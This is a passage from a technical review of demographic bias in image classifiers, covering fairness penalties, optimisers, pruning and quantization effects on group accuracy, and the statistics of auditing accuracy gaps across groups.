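The same paper's evidence from chest X-rays is weaker. On the test set, a network that detected five conditions had an average AUC gap between men and women of 0.047. The gap was 0.087 with a penalty meant to equalise the groups' error rates, 0.049 with a worst-group loss and 0.028 with the equal-loss penalty. But the test set had only 234 images, so a few patients could change these figures considerably. On the validation set of roughly 45,000 images, the average gap was at most 0.011 for each of these methods. Although the equal-loss penalty narrowed the test gap between men and women, it widened the differences between age groups in detecting consolidation, a filling of the lung's air spaces.

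### Replies to the overfitting objection

Sagawa and colleagues had already shown that, with strong weight decay or early stopping, most of the fairness achieved in training on CelebA carried over to the test images. But their network had to recognise hair colour, which was the same task in training and testing. A face recognition network has to distinguish people it has never seen, so these methods may not work as well for it.

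Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) accept that large networks overfit to fairness penalties. In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, they train the network normally and then apply the penalty while adjusting only the last layer. In a ResNet-50 with two categories, that layer has about 4,100 adjustable numbers out of more than 23 million, so it has much less capacity to memorise the training data. The method can't repair features that describe one group poorly, because the earlier layers, which produce those features, stay the same. It also doesn't transfer directly to face recognition, where engineers discard the last layer after training.

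*FIFA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that fully trained ResNet-10 networks on CelebA had similar error rates in training and testing, but differed much more in fairness. It measures fairness by equalised odds, which requires equal true and false positive rates across groups. The gap between training and testing was more than ten times as large for equalised odds as for classification error. The paper recommends larger margins for small subgroups. In the simplest version of its theory, the margin for a category is proportional to n^(−1/4), where n is its number of images, so a category with a sixteenth as many images gets twice the margin. Because these margins correct for small numbers of images, they give little guidance when groups are equally large.

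Evidence on overfitting from outside image classification is mixed. *Equal Improvability* (2022) reports no overfitting to its fairness penalty in a five-layer network trained on German credit records. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) reports overfitting in every method it tested on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records, especially with few training examples. More training data should therefore reduce overfitting, even if the balance between groups stays the same.

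*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) replaces the penalty with a layer that corrects the model's outputs. Suppose a batch has equally many people from two groups, with average scores of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. To equalise the averages with the smallest possible change, the layer lowers every A score by 0.1 and raises every B score by 0.1. It also corrects the scores for new images, so the averages stay equal after training. But the layer needs to know each person's group, and equal average scores don't guarantee equal accuracy. If 60 percent of A and 40 percent of B had the condition the classifier predicts, the correction would make accurate scores worse.

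### The optimiser

Two networks trained with the same loss function can have different accuracy gaps between groups, because the optimiser affects which patterns a network learns first. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how strongly the weight affects the loss. Adam also divides each step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. For two weights with steady gradients of 1 and 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, SGD takes steps of 0.1 and 0.001, while Adam takes steps of about 0.1 for both. Adam can therefore learn patterns with small gradients sooner. Muon, a newer optimiser, does something similar for whole matrices of weights.

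*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that Adam gave better worst-group accuracy than SGD, the usual optimiser for image networks, on several datasets with spurious correlations. One of these datasets pairs a handwritten digit with a photograph of an object. The digit is the easier clue, but only the object always agrees with the label. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) reports that Muon and a related optimiser, Shampoo, also did better than SGD on the worst group in these paired images, using a ResNet-34.

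Which optimizer does better depends on how strong the misleading clue is. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes tests on images of digits in which a single pixel indicated the label of most training images. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better than Adam and Muon on images where it indicated the wrong digit. As the pixel grew brighter, it harmed SGD more than the other two. A faint clue produces small gradients, so SGD may barely learn it, while Adam still takes full-sized steps towards it.

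Neither SGD nor Adam is always fairer on photographs of people, either. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports that SGD tended to give higher accuracy and smaller gaps than Adam on CelebA, while Adam did better on Fitz17k, a collection of skin disease photographs. The choice of optimiser had a larger and more consistent effect on accuracy and fairness than network size or the number of images per training step. A comparison of architectures can therefore mislead if each network has a different optimiser, or if they all share one that suits only some of them.

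## Compression: pruning a face attribute classifier

Before a network runs on a phone or a camera, engineers often compress it to reduce the memory and power it needs. Compression can remove most of a network's weights with little loss of average accuracy. In the best-known test, on a classifier for blond hair, compression added errors unevenly across groups, and which group was affected most depends on how the errors are counted. Later studies found that moderate pruning can leave bias almost unchanged, while heavy compression can widen accuracy gaps even when the groups are about the same size.

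### Pruning and quantization

Magnitude pruning sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. Suppose a layer multiplies four inputs by the weights 0.9, −0.6, 0.05 and −0.02 and adds up the results. Pruning half of the weights removes the last two. If every input is 1, the output barely changes, from 0.33 to 0.30. But if the third input is 1 and the others are 0, the output falls from 0.05 to 0. Pruning can therefore remove a pattern that matters for only a few images without much effect on average accuracy. Engineers usually prune in stages and continue training between them so that the remaining weights can adapt. ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, and pruning 95 percent of them leaves about 580,000.

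Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each one less precisely. Networks normally use 32 bits per weight. With b bits, a common method rounds each weight to a multiple of

step = largest weight ÷ (2^(b − 1) − 1)

If the largest weight is 1.27, 8 bits give a step of 1.27/127 = 0.01, so a weight of 0.083 becomes 0.08. With 4 bits the step is 1.27/7 = 0.18, and the same weight becomes 0.

### Blond hair in CelebA

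In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell whether a celebrity in a CelebA photograph is blond. Blond women make up 14 percent of the training images and blond men 0.85 percent. The researchers pruned between 30 and 99 percent of the weights during training, and trained 30 networks at each pruning level to reduce the influence of chance.

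Removing 95 percent of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.73 to 93.39 percent. The table shows error rates before and after this pruning, averaged over ten networks. A false positive is a non-blond person whom the network labels blond, and a false negative is a blond person whom it labels non-blond.

| Group | False positive rate | False negative rate | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.93% → 1.39% | 62.65% → 67.92% | 2.37% → 2.95% |
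| Women | 4.12% → 4.39% | 19.09% → 26.78% | 7.15% → 8.92% |
| Younger people | 2.59% → 2.67% | 21.35% → 28.57% | 5.17% → 6.23% |
| Older people | 3.18% → 4.32% | 24.47% → 33.13% | 5.73% → 7.78% |
| Younger men | 0.81% → 0.86% | 60.45% → 66.02% | 2.28% → 2.47% |
| Older men | 1.12% → 2.25% | 66.87% → 71.53% | 2.50% → 3.73% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise that pruning raised false positives by 49.5 percent for men and only 6.3 percent for women. These rises are 0.46 and 0.27 percentage points, and the relative figure for men is large mainly because their rate was so low before pruning. False negatives rose more for women, by 7.7 points compared with 5.3 for men. The total error rate rose by almost the same proportion for both, 24.5 percent for men and 24.7 percent for women. Since women's error rate was already three times as high, pruning added about 18 errors per 1,000 photographs of women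 and 6 per 1,000 photographs of men. Women's accuracy went from 4.8 points below men's to 6.0 points below.

The paper links the rise in men's false positives to the rarity of blond men. But only men who aren't blond can be false positives, and by the rates in the table they make up about 98 percent of the men. Errors on blond men are false negatives, and men's false negative rate rose by fewer percentage points than women's. The paper's explanation does have some support, because of the blond people the full network had identified, the pruned network missed about 14 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women.

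The evidence on age is more consistent. Pruning increased false positives, false negatives and total errors more for older people than for younger people, in both absolute and relative terms, and the accuracy gap between the two groups grew from 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. Nearly all of the extra false positives among men came from older men, whose false positive rate doubled while that of younger men hardly changed. This could be because the pruned networks confuse grey or white hair with blond, though Hooker and colleagues did not test this.

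### Finding the affected images without group labels

A table like this requires a group label for every person, which most image collections lack. Hooker and colleagues therefore propose searching for images on which compressed and uncompressed networks disagree, which they call compression-identified exemplars.

In the simpler version, a photograph is an exemplar if most of the 30 uncompressed networks label it blond and most of the 30 compressed ones do not. The other version scores every photograph by adding up the change in votes for each label. If the votes for blond fall from 18 to 12, the votes against rise from 12 to 18, and the score is 6 + 6 = 12. If the votes for blond fall from 30 to 16, the majority stays the same, but the score is 14 + 14 = 28. An auditor can look through the highest-scoring photographs first.

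Pruning 30 percent of the weights produced 555 exemplars by majority vote, and pruning 95 percent produced 5,057. Two kinds of 8-bit quantization produced 404 and 414. Rare attributes were overrepresented among the exemplars, as the researchers expected. The exemplars were also hard to classify, and networks with 95 percent of their weights pruned were right on only 45.6 percent of them. This is partly because of how the exemplars were selected. With two possible labels, one of the two majorities must be wrong on each exemplar, so accuracy far above 50 percent is unlikely.

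The method finds candidate photographs, but a person still has to look at them to notice that many show, say, older men. Training 60 networks also takes a lot of computation. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) found that most exemplars were photographs for which the uncompressed network's prediction was already uncertain, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. An auditor could therefore shortlist such photographs with a single network before compressing anything.

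### Why one group can lose more than another

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derive a limit on how much pruning can harm each group. They define a group's added loss as its average loss after pruning minus its average loss before. If d is the distance between the old and new weights (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), then

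added loss ≤ gradient norm × d + ½ × largest Hessian eigenvalue × d² + remainder

The gradient norm measures how steeply the group's loss rises when the weights move in the direction that increases it fastest. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most sharply.

Suppose pruning moves the weights by a distance d of 0.5. For group A, with a gradient norm of 0.1 and an eigenvalue of 2, the upper bound on the increase in loss, ignoring the remainder, is 0.1 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.25 = 0.30. For group B, with a norm of 0.4 and an eigenvalue of 6, it is 0.20 + 0.75 = 0.95. Because these are upper bounds, B's loss could still rise less than A's. The remainder grows with the cube of d, so the first two terms are less reliable when pruning removes most of the weights.

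A group's size affects its gradient norm. At a minimum of the training loss, the groups' gradients, weighted by group size, cancel out. If group A has nine times as many images as group B, A's gradient norm must be a ninth of B's, so the bound allows pruning to harm B more. If the groups are the same size, their gradient norms are equal.

Pruning can open a gap between two equally large groups even when their gradients have equal norms. The gradients point in opposite directions, so to a first approximation any change in the weights that raises group A's loss by 0.03 lowers group B's by 0.03. This calculation doesn't predict which group's loss will rise. The curvature of the loss can also differ between groups, and Tran and colleagues show that it tends to be larger for a group whose images lie close to the decision boundary. For an image with predicted probability p, the curvature depends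 on the factor p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. A group with more borderline photographs is therefore more exposed to pruning, even if both groups have the same number of images.

### Tests on balanced groups

Tran and colleagues ran their main experiments on UTKFace, a set of face images in which 42 percent show white people and 7 percent show people labeled "Others". As they pruned a network that classified ethnicity, its accuracy rose for white faces and dropped sharply for "Others".

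The paper's appendices report tests on the same dataset split by gender, where the groups are nearly equal in size. The accuracy gap between men and women again widened as pruning increased. But before any rebalancing, the gradient norm was larger for men than for women, although under the theory the two should be about equal. The network had probably not reached the minimum that the theory assumes.

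A bigger problem with these tests is that the network was predicting gender itself. If pruning makes a network answer "man" more often, accuracy rises for men and falls for women, even if the network can tell men and women apart as well as before. The ethnicity results have the same weakness. In a test that compared accuracy at predicting ethnicity across age groups, the gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 17.9 points with 30 percent of the weights pruned to 13.4 points with 90 percent pruned.

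Lin, Kim and Joo's *FairGRAPE* (2022) allows a comparison of the two situations. They pruned a ResNet-34 trained on FairFace, which is roughly balanced by race but not matched for gender within each racial group. The table shows accuracy before and after magnitude pruning, averaged over three runs.

| Group | Images | Predicting gender | Predicting race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18,612 | 94.6% → 82.9% | 73.9% → 64.7% |
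| Hispanic | 14,990 | 95.9% → 87.2% | 59.6% → 8.6% |
| East Asian | 13,837 | 94.7% → 82.2% | 77.6% → 78.3% |
| Indian | 13,835 | 96.3% → 86.2% | 75.4% → 37.8% |
| Black | 13,789 | 90.5% → 78.9% | 83.2% → 77.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 12,210 | 94.4% → 82.2% | 66.9% → 31.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 10,425 | 95.6% → 88.3% | 66.2% → 30.0% |

When the network classified faces into seven racial groups, pruning left it almost unable to label Hispanic faces correctly but didn't change its accuracy on East Asian faces, although there were slightly more Hispanic faces. When it predicted gender, the losses were much more similar across groups, ranging from 7 to 13 points, but the gap between the best and worst racial groups still grew from 5.8 to 9.4 points. Rarity doesn't explain the uneven losses, because accuracy fell least for Middle Eastern faces, the smallest group. Accuracy was lowest for Black faces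 before and after pruning, but it fell about as much for them as for white faces.

Quantization has been tested on balanced data too. In *Compressed Models Decompress Race Biases*, Neto, Caldeira and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-34 for face recognition on the racially balanced BUPT-Balanced collection. They then quantized it with a method that adjusts the network using face images, either the balanced training photographs or synthetic faces. The table gives accuracy on Racial Faces in the Wild for the best and worst groups.

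| Bits per weight | Images used to quantize | Caucasian | African | Gap (points) | African errors ÷ Caucasian errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | none | 96.6% | 93.4% | 3.2 | 1.95 |
| 8 | balanced photographs | 95.0% | 91.0% | 4.0 | 1.80 |
| 8 | synthetic | 96.0% | 92.5% | 3.5 | 1.89 |
| 6 | balanced photographs | 89.2% | 82.8% | 6.4 | 1.60 |
| 6 | synthetic | 94.6% | 91.1% | 3.5 | 1.64 |

With the training photographs, quantizing from 32 to 6 bits added about 11 errors per 100 comparisons of African faces and 7 per 100 of Caucasian faces. This doubled the gap between the two error rates in percentage points, but their ratio fell because the error rate for Caucasian faces grew by a larger factor.

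With synthetic images, the same 6-bit precision hardly widened the gap. Balance between groups can't be the reason, since a classifier labelled well over half of the synthetic faces Caucasian and only about a tenth African. Neto and colleagues suggest that the synthetic faces added variety that the training photographs lacked, but they did not isolate the cause. The risk is mostly below 8 bits. On four publicly available networks trained on a larger, unbalanced collection, 8-bit quantization with real images changed average accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

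### When pruning adds little bias

Iofinova and colleagues also used CelebA and ResNet-18 but got a more favourable result than Hooker and colleagues. They trained for longer and pruned the smallest weights across the whole network instead of the smallest in each layer. Suppose one layer has weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 and another has 0.5, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04. Pruning half of each layer removes the 0.7 and keeps the 0.06. Pruning the smallest half of all eight weights keeps the 0.7, a much stronger connection, and removes the 0.06. With this global method, a network trained on all 40 of CelebA's attributes was 90.4 percent accurate unpruned, 91.0 percent with 90 percent of its weights pruned, and 91.1 percent with 99.5 percent pruned.

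The researchers measured bias by comparing the network's predictions with the true labels. If 80 percent of the people who wear earrings are women, but women make up 85 percent of those the network labels as wearing them, the difference is 5 percentage points. They call this bias amplification, but it differs from both Wang and colleagues' measure of leaked gender information and Bell and Sagun's factor k. It measures how much predictions exaggerate the link between an attribute and a group, so it doesn't show whether an accuracy gap changed.

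By this measure, with sex as the group, the average over the attributes was 1.7 points before pruning, 2.1 at 90 percent pruning, 2.4 at 95 percent and 4.0 at 99.5 percent. For blond hair, it was 2.4 points both before pruning and at 90 percent, and 3.6 at 99.5 percent. It rose much more for some vaguer attributes, such as "oval face", where it went from 4.2 to 17.0 points.

Pruning had almost no effect on networks trained to predict a single attribute, but those networks were more biased to begin with. For "oval face", the unpruned single-attribute network had a bias of about 15 points. Iofinova and colleagues suggest that learning 40 attributes together forces a network to build richer features, which extreme pruning then removes. If we only compared bias before and after pruning, the single-attribute network would seem safe, though it is about as biased as the most heavily pruned joint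 network.

Heavily pruned networks were also less certain, with the share of predictions between 0.1 and 0.9 rising from 14 to 28 percent, and they gave the less common answer too rarely. Resetting each attribute's threshold, so that the network gave each answer about as often as it was true, nearly removed the bias at up to 90 percent pruning. This remedy needs no group labels. Having people correct the least certain 5 percent of predictions reduced the average bias of the most heavily pruned networks by 23 percent.

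Part of the apparent effect of pruning came from preprocessing. CelebA's labellers used whole photographs to judge whether people wore neckties, but the standard crop often cuts the tie off, so a network has to predict it from other clues such as sex. At 99.5 percent pruning, the bias for neckties was 8.7 points with cropped photographs and 3.1 points with whole ones.

Results can also differ between datasets. Stoychev and Gunes (2022), in *The Effect of Model Compression on Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, found that compression widened the gender gap on CK+, a collection of posed expressions, but not on the larger RAF-DB. According to *Model Compression Techniques in Biometrics Applications* (2024), pruning 10 percent of the weights widened the gap on CK+ from 2.4 to 15.6 points, while 8-bit quantization left it about the same. Removing the smallest tenth of the weights rarely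 changes a network that much, so the result needs to be replicated on more faces before anyone relies on it. Average accuracy can also improve while accuracy for one group falls. In speech recognition, *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports that removing two layers slightly lowered the overall error rate but raised it by 0.9 points for Black speakers.

### Compression that takes groups into account

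Lin and colleagues' method, FairGRAPE, estimates how much each weight matters to each group by multiplying the weight by the gradient of that group's loss and squaring the result. It then selects the weights to keep one at a time, each time taking the most important remaining weight for the group that has so far lost the largest share of its total importance. On the gender task, the accuracy gap between racial groups was 7.4 points, compared with 9.4 under magnitude pruning, and accuracy on Black faces was 85.4 percent instead of 78.9.

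Most of that gain doesn't depend on considering groups. SNIP, an existing method that also uses gradients but ignores groups, had the same 7.4-point gap and was 85.2 percent accurate on Black faces. FairGRAPE had a clearer advantage when the network predicted race. Its accuracy on Middle Eastern faces was 48.6 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for SNIP.

Tran and colleagues instead add a constraint to the loss that pushes every group's average loss towards the overall average. In their test with age groups, applying it after 90 percent pruning cut the gap from 13.4 to 5.0 points but lowered overall accuracy from 55.9 to 47.2 percent.

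*FairQuant* (Woergaard and Selvan, 2026) applies group-specific importance to quantization. The method gives more bits to the parts of a network that matter most to any group and fewer to the rest. One version also learns the number of bits during further training, with a penalty on the difference between the highest and lowest group losses. Woergaard and Selvan tested the method on two collections of skin images, dividing patients by skin type in Fitzpatrick17k and by recorded sex in ISIC 2019. The table compares the learned version, which uses between 4.1 and 4.4 bits per weight on average, with uniform 4-bit quantization.

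| Network and data | Average accuracy: 32 bits | uniform 4 bits | FairQuant | Worst-group accuracy: 32 bits | uniform 4 bits | FairQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Fitzpatrick17k | 50.6% | 23.4% | 45.3% | 44.1% | 19.0% | 41.5% |
| TinyViT, Fitzpatrick17k | 56.3% | 3.0% | 53.6% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 48.2% |
| TinyViT, ISIC | 84.8% | 53.3% | 82.7% | 82.9% | 47.6% | 81.1% |
| DeiT-Tiny, ISIC | 81.3% | 81.4% | 81.1% | 81.0% | 79.1% | 79.3% |

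DeiT-Tiny is the clearest case of an average hiding harm. With uniform 4-bit weights, its average accuracy stayed the same, but the gap between groups grew from 0.8 to 5.7 points. (One of the three groups is patients with no recorded sex, and the paper doesn't report which groups produced the gap.) FairQuant barely improved DeiT-Tiny's results for the worst group. On Fitzpatrick17k, uniform 4-bit quantization shrank TinyViT's gap from 12.6 to 1.9 points, but only because the network had stopped working for every group.

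The large gains in the other rows may come more from extra training than from the use of group information. FairQuant trained each network for ten more passes through the data, while the uniform versions had no further training. On ISIC, another FairQuant version of ResNet-50 was 8 points more accurate than the uncompressed network, a gain that Woergaard and Selvan attribute to the extra training. Giving the uniform 4-bit networks the same ten passes would show how much the group information contributes. Uniform 8-bit quantization, with no further training, kept worst-group accuracy within half a point of the original in every test, so an engineer who can use 8 bits may not need a special method.

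*FairCompressAgent* (Guo and Shi, 2026) uses a language model to choose the compression method. The model tries different kinds of compression and checks each result against the user's limits. Guo and Shi prepared 40 compressed versions of VGG-11, an older convolutional network, for diagnosing 114 skin conditions in Fitzpatrick17k. One request allowed a loss of at most one point of precision and no increase in the average difference in true positive rates between light and dark skin. (The paper defines this measure as a sum over the conditions, but the reported values are plausible only as an average.) Three of the eight versions that combined pruning and quantization met the request, but none of the eight that used only pruning or the eight that used only quantization did. This suggests that many versions fell close to the limits and that chance decided some of the outcomes.

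The program chose a version that used low-rank factorization, which replaces a large grid of weights with the product of two thinner ones. A layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights has 16.8 million numbers, while two grids of 4,096 × 512 have 4.2 million together. Storage fell by 60 percent. On new images, precision rose from 52.8 to 53.6 percent, and the difference between skin tones fell from 26.5 to 25.6 points. Guo and Shi do not report accuracy for the worse-off group, so the smaller difference could come from gains on one skin tone or losses on the other. The program reported that none of the 40 versions met a stricter request for a difference of at most 20 points and a fifth less storage.

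## How to tell a design effect from a data effect or from chance

Some of the differences between compressed networks were so small that a few photographs could have produced them, and the same can happen in any comparison of designs. Suppose an engineer trains two networks to detect smiles. Network P is 92 percent accurate on group A and 86 percent on group B, while network Q is 91 percent accurate on A and 88 percent on B. Q's gap is 3 points, half of P's. Q's layers may be the reason, but Q may also have had better training pictures, a more suitable learning rate or a lucky training run. An auditor can test these explanations one at a time.

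### An audit in order

| Step | Rival explanation that it removes |
|---|---|
| 1. Report accuracy and both error rates for each group, at the threshold the system will use | The average hides a gap, or the gap shrank only because A's accuracy fell |
| 2. Train P and Q on the same images and labels, and test them on the same images | One network had better data or an easier test |
| 3. Change one design choice at a time | Another setting, such as pretraining, made the difference |
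| 4. Repeat the training with several seeds | One network was lucky |
| 5. Train a separate network of each design for each group | B's images are harder even for a network that learns nothing else |
| 6. Test untrained networks of each design | The test photographs favour A before any learning takes place |
| 7. Repeat everything on a second dataset | The result holds only for one collection of photographs |

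If nobody has labelled the groups, the auditor cannot take the first step and might instead start with the images that compressed and uncompressed networks classify differently.

The third step needs care because a learning rate that suits P may not suit Q. In a fair comparison, both networks get the same number of tuning attempts, using images outside the test set.

Steps 5 and 6 help show how much of the gap comes from the images. If separate networks for A and B already show most of the gap (an amplification factor near 1), sharing a network is not the main cause. A gap in untrained networks can come from the images as well as the architecture, so it also helps to compare raw pixels. The untrained test works best for face recognition, where even random features produce a ranking of faces.

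If P and Q still have gaps of 6 and 3 points after all seven steps, the design explains the difference between the two gaps, but Q's 3-point gap may still come from the data. To measure the data's contribution, the auditor has to keep the design fixed and change the data.

### How many test images

A test set is a sample of the people the classifier will meet, so the measured gap has a margin of error. For accuracies a and b on two groups with n test images each, the usual 95 percent margin is

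1.96 × √( a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n )

Suppose accuracy is 92 percent on group A and 90 percent on group B. With 1,000 test images per group, the gap is 2 ± 2.5 points, so the true gap could be zero or more than 4 points. With 10,000 images per group, it is 2 ± 0.8 points.

The size of the smaller group limits how precisely the accuracy gap can be measured. With 10,000 images of A and 200 of B, the margin of error is 4.2 points, and collecting more images of A would hardly reduce it. Error rates for rare conditions are even less certain. If 5 percent of 1,000 skin photographs show melanoma, the true positive rate is estimated from only 50 images, and a rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of 11 points.

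Comparing two networks on the same test images can be more precise, because an unusually hard set of images lowers the accuracy of both. Only the images that exactly one network gets right affect the difference. If Q is right on 30 of B's 1,000 images that P gets wrong, and P is right on 10 that Q gets wrong, Q's advantage on B is 2 percentage points. The margin of error for that advantage is about 1.96 × √(30 + 10) ÷ 1,000, or 1.2 points.

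In face verification, the number of comparisons exaggerates the amount of evidence because many pairs share a photograph. One photograph each of 1,000 people makes 499,500 pairs of strangers, but a single blurred photograph affects 999 of them. Researchers often estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the test set and measures how much the result varies. Conti and Clémençon, in *Assessing Performance and Fairness Metrics in Face Recognition*, explain that the ordinary bootstrap is not valid for error rates calculated over pairs and needs a correction called recentering.

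### How many training runs

A larger test set does nothing about luck in training. Suppose the gap varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the auditor trains P and Q three times each. The usual statistical test can tell them apart only if their average gaps differ by at least

2.78 × 1 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 2.3 points

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. With ten seeds each, a difference of 0.9 points is enough to pass the test. With three seeds each, the test also misses many real differences. It would miss a true difference of 2.3 points nearly half of the time, and the true difference would have to be about 3.1 points for the test to detect it four times in five.

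An auditor with only one run of each network can't calculate how much the accuracy gap varies between runs. If the standard deviation is 1 point, two runs of the same network will have gaps more than 2 points apart about one time in six. The risk of mistaking chance for a design effect grows when many networks are compared. With that standard deviation, if someone trained 29 identical networks once each, the largest and smallest gaps would typically be about 4 points apart, so a ranking could look meaningful even though only the seeds differed.

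### The order of the training pictures

The seed fixes both the network's starting weights and the order in which it receives the training examples. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* by training small networks 50 times with both varying, 50 times with only the starting weights varying and 50 times with only the order varying. They measured unfairness by average odds, the average of the gaps between men and women in true positive rate and in false positive rate.

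Changing only the order of the training data made average odds vary about as much as changing both the order and the starting weights, while changing only the starting weights made it vary far less. The gap also varied considerably from one pass through the data (an epoch) to the next, although the overall F1 score stayed fairly steady. It followed a similar pattern across epochs in runs with the same order but different starting weights, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 for runs with the same starting weights but different orders.

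Training adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, and the most recent batches strongly influenced the gap. Predictions for underrepresented groups were less certain, so small adjustments reversed them more often. In the income data, women with high incomes were the rarest group, and the share whose prediction changed at least once was almost twice that of any other group.

Ganesh and colleagues could steer each group's accuracy by choosing which examples came last in one extra epoch, without adding or removing any. A developer could use this to narrow a gap between groups, or to make a network look fairer in an audit than it would after ordinary training.

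These results are only partly about images. The main experiments predicted income from US census tables, using networks with a single hidden layer of 64 units. The image test, on smiling in CelebA, gave similar correlations (0.92 and 0.01), but it trained only a small network on fixed features from a pretrained ResNet-50. The starting weights may matter more when a whole image network trains from scratch. The explanation also depends on some groups being rare, so the gap may vary less on balanced data.

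*An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Ganesh, 2023) compared 65 gender classifiers trained from scratch on the UTKFace photographs. The classifiers differed in random seed, learning rate, batch size, optimiser, how the training pictures were altered, and architecture (two ResNets and a wider version). Overall accuracy ranged only from 92.05 to 93.17 percent, but accuracy on Asian faces varied by 3.2 percentage points, and the seed affected it more than any of the design choices did. The three architectures are closely related, however, so this doesn't show that the seed would matter more than a switch from convolution to attention.

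For older Asian people, accuracy ranged from 88.46 percent with the worst network to 98.08 percent with the best. These percentages equal 46/52 and 51/52, so the test set probably had 52 photographs of this group, and the best network classified only five more of them correctly than the worst. A report on such a small group should give the counts as well as the percentages.

A comparison based on one run per design therefore mixes the effect of the design with the effect of the order of its last few batches. If repeated retraining takes too much compute, Ganesh and colleagues suggest measuring the gap after each of many epochs in a single run. In their income data, the spread over epochs 100 to 300 of one run closely matched the spread over 200 separate runs. This shortcut may understate the spread in image networks that finish training with a learning rate close to zero, because their weights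 barely change in the last epochs. Both studies kept the same training-test split throughout, so their results leave out any variation from changing the split.

### How the grouping changes the result

An auditor has to choose where one skin tone group ends and the next begins, and any boundary is somewhat arbitrary. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) trained four architectures to distinguish benign from malignant lesions on two image collections, with five seeds each. They measured skin tone from the pixels around the lesion, then divided the images into three or six groups. The table shows the gap in true positive rate between the best and worst groups, in percentage points.

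| Network | BCN20000, three groups | BCN20000, six groups | HAM10000, three groups | HAM10000, six groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 26.0 | 35.3 | 16.1 | 26.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.9 | 20.4 | 23.6 | 28.4 |
| Swin Transformer | 21.6 | 29.2 | 27.9 | 37.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 33.2 | 36.0 |

Dividing the same predictions into six groups instead of three raised ResNet50's gap on BCN20000 from 26.0 to 35.3 points. Paxton and colleagues suggest that broad groups average out differences within them. If the six groups are subdivisions of the original three, the gap cannot shrink, because each original group's rate is an average of the rates of its parts.

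Chance also widens the gap when the groups are smaller and more numerous. Suppose a classifier's true detection rate for malignant lesions is 75 percent on every skin tone. With three groups of 100 malignant images, the measured rates of the best and worst groups would differ by about 7 points on average. With six groups of 50, they would differ by about 15. Averaging over seeds does not remove this chance gap, because every run uses the same test images. The study doesn't show how much of the increase was real, and its authors warn that darker skin was underrepresented.

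The number of groups can also change which design looks best. On BCN20000, MobileNetV2 had the second-smallest gap in overall accuracy with three groups (5.1 points) and the largest with six (11.5 points).

The choice of dataset mattered even more. With three groups, EfficientNet-B0 had the smallest true positive gap on BCN20000 and the largest on HAM10000, while ResNet50 had the largest on BCN20000 and the smallest on HAM10000. An auditor who had only one of these datasets and recommended the network with the smallest gap would have chosen the one with the largest gap on the other. Some of this reversal may be noise from small groups, but either way, one dataset is a poor basis for choosing an architecture.

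One alternative is to estimate accuracy as a smooth curve over the whole range of skin tones, without dividing it into groups. When Paxton and colleagues did this, accuracy rose and fell at different skin tones for benign and malignant lesions, rather than simply falling as skin tone moved away from their reference. The curve is still uncertain where there are few images, but the graph shows this uncertainty.

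### How the measure changes the result

Even when the groups are fixed, two reasonable measures can rank two systems in opposite orders. The invented figures below are false matches per 100,000 comparisons in four groups. The geometric mean of four rates is the fourth root of their product.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Worst ÷ best | Worst ÷ geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
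| System X | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| System Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

X looks less fair by the first ratio because one group does unusually well, while Y looks less fair by the second because one group does unusually badly. The second ratio is more useful here for protecting the worst-off group, and the plain rate of 6 in 100,000 is more useful still.

The choice of bias measure matters for certification. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, October 2026) reports that research by Fime, a product-testing company, and academic partners found no single measure that can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* describes a comparison of 19 measures and concludes that the right one depends on the type of bias.

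With 19 measures to choose from, a developer can probably find a flattering one. If the measures were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there would be a 62 percent chance that at least one showed a "significant" difference where none existed. Real measures overlap, so the actual chance is lower, but the auditor should still choose the groups and the measure before looking at the results.

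*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) also reports strong disagreement between measures, but its evidence is weak. In its results table, accuracy and both error rates rank the four groups in the same order, and an accuracy of 90 percent is impossible with the error rates of 5 and 3 percent listed beside it. The paper groups people by the first letter of their names, and such arbitrary groups suggest a useful check. An auditor can shuffle the group labels at random many times and measure the gap between groups after each shuffle. A real gap should be larger than nearly all of these.

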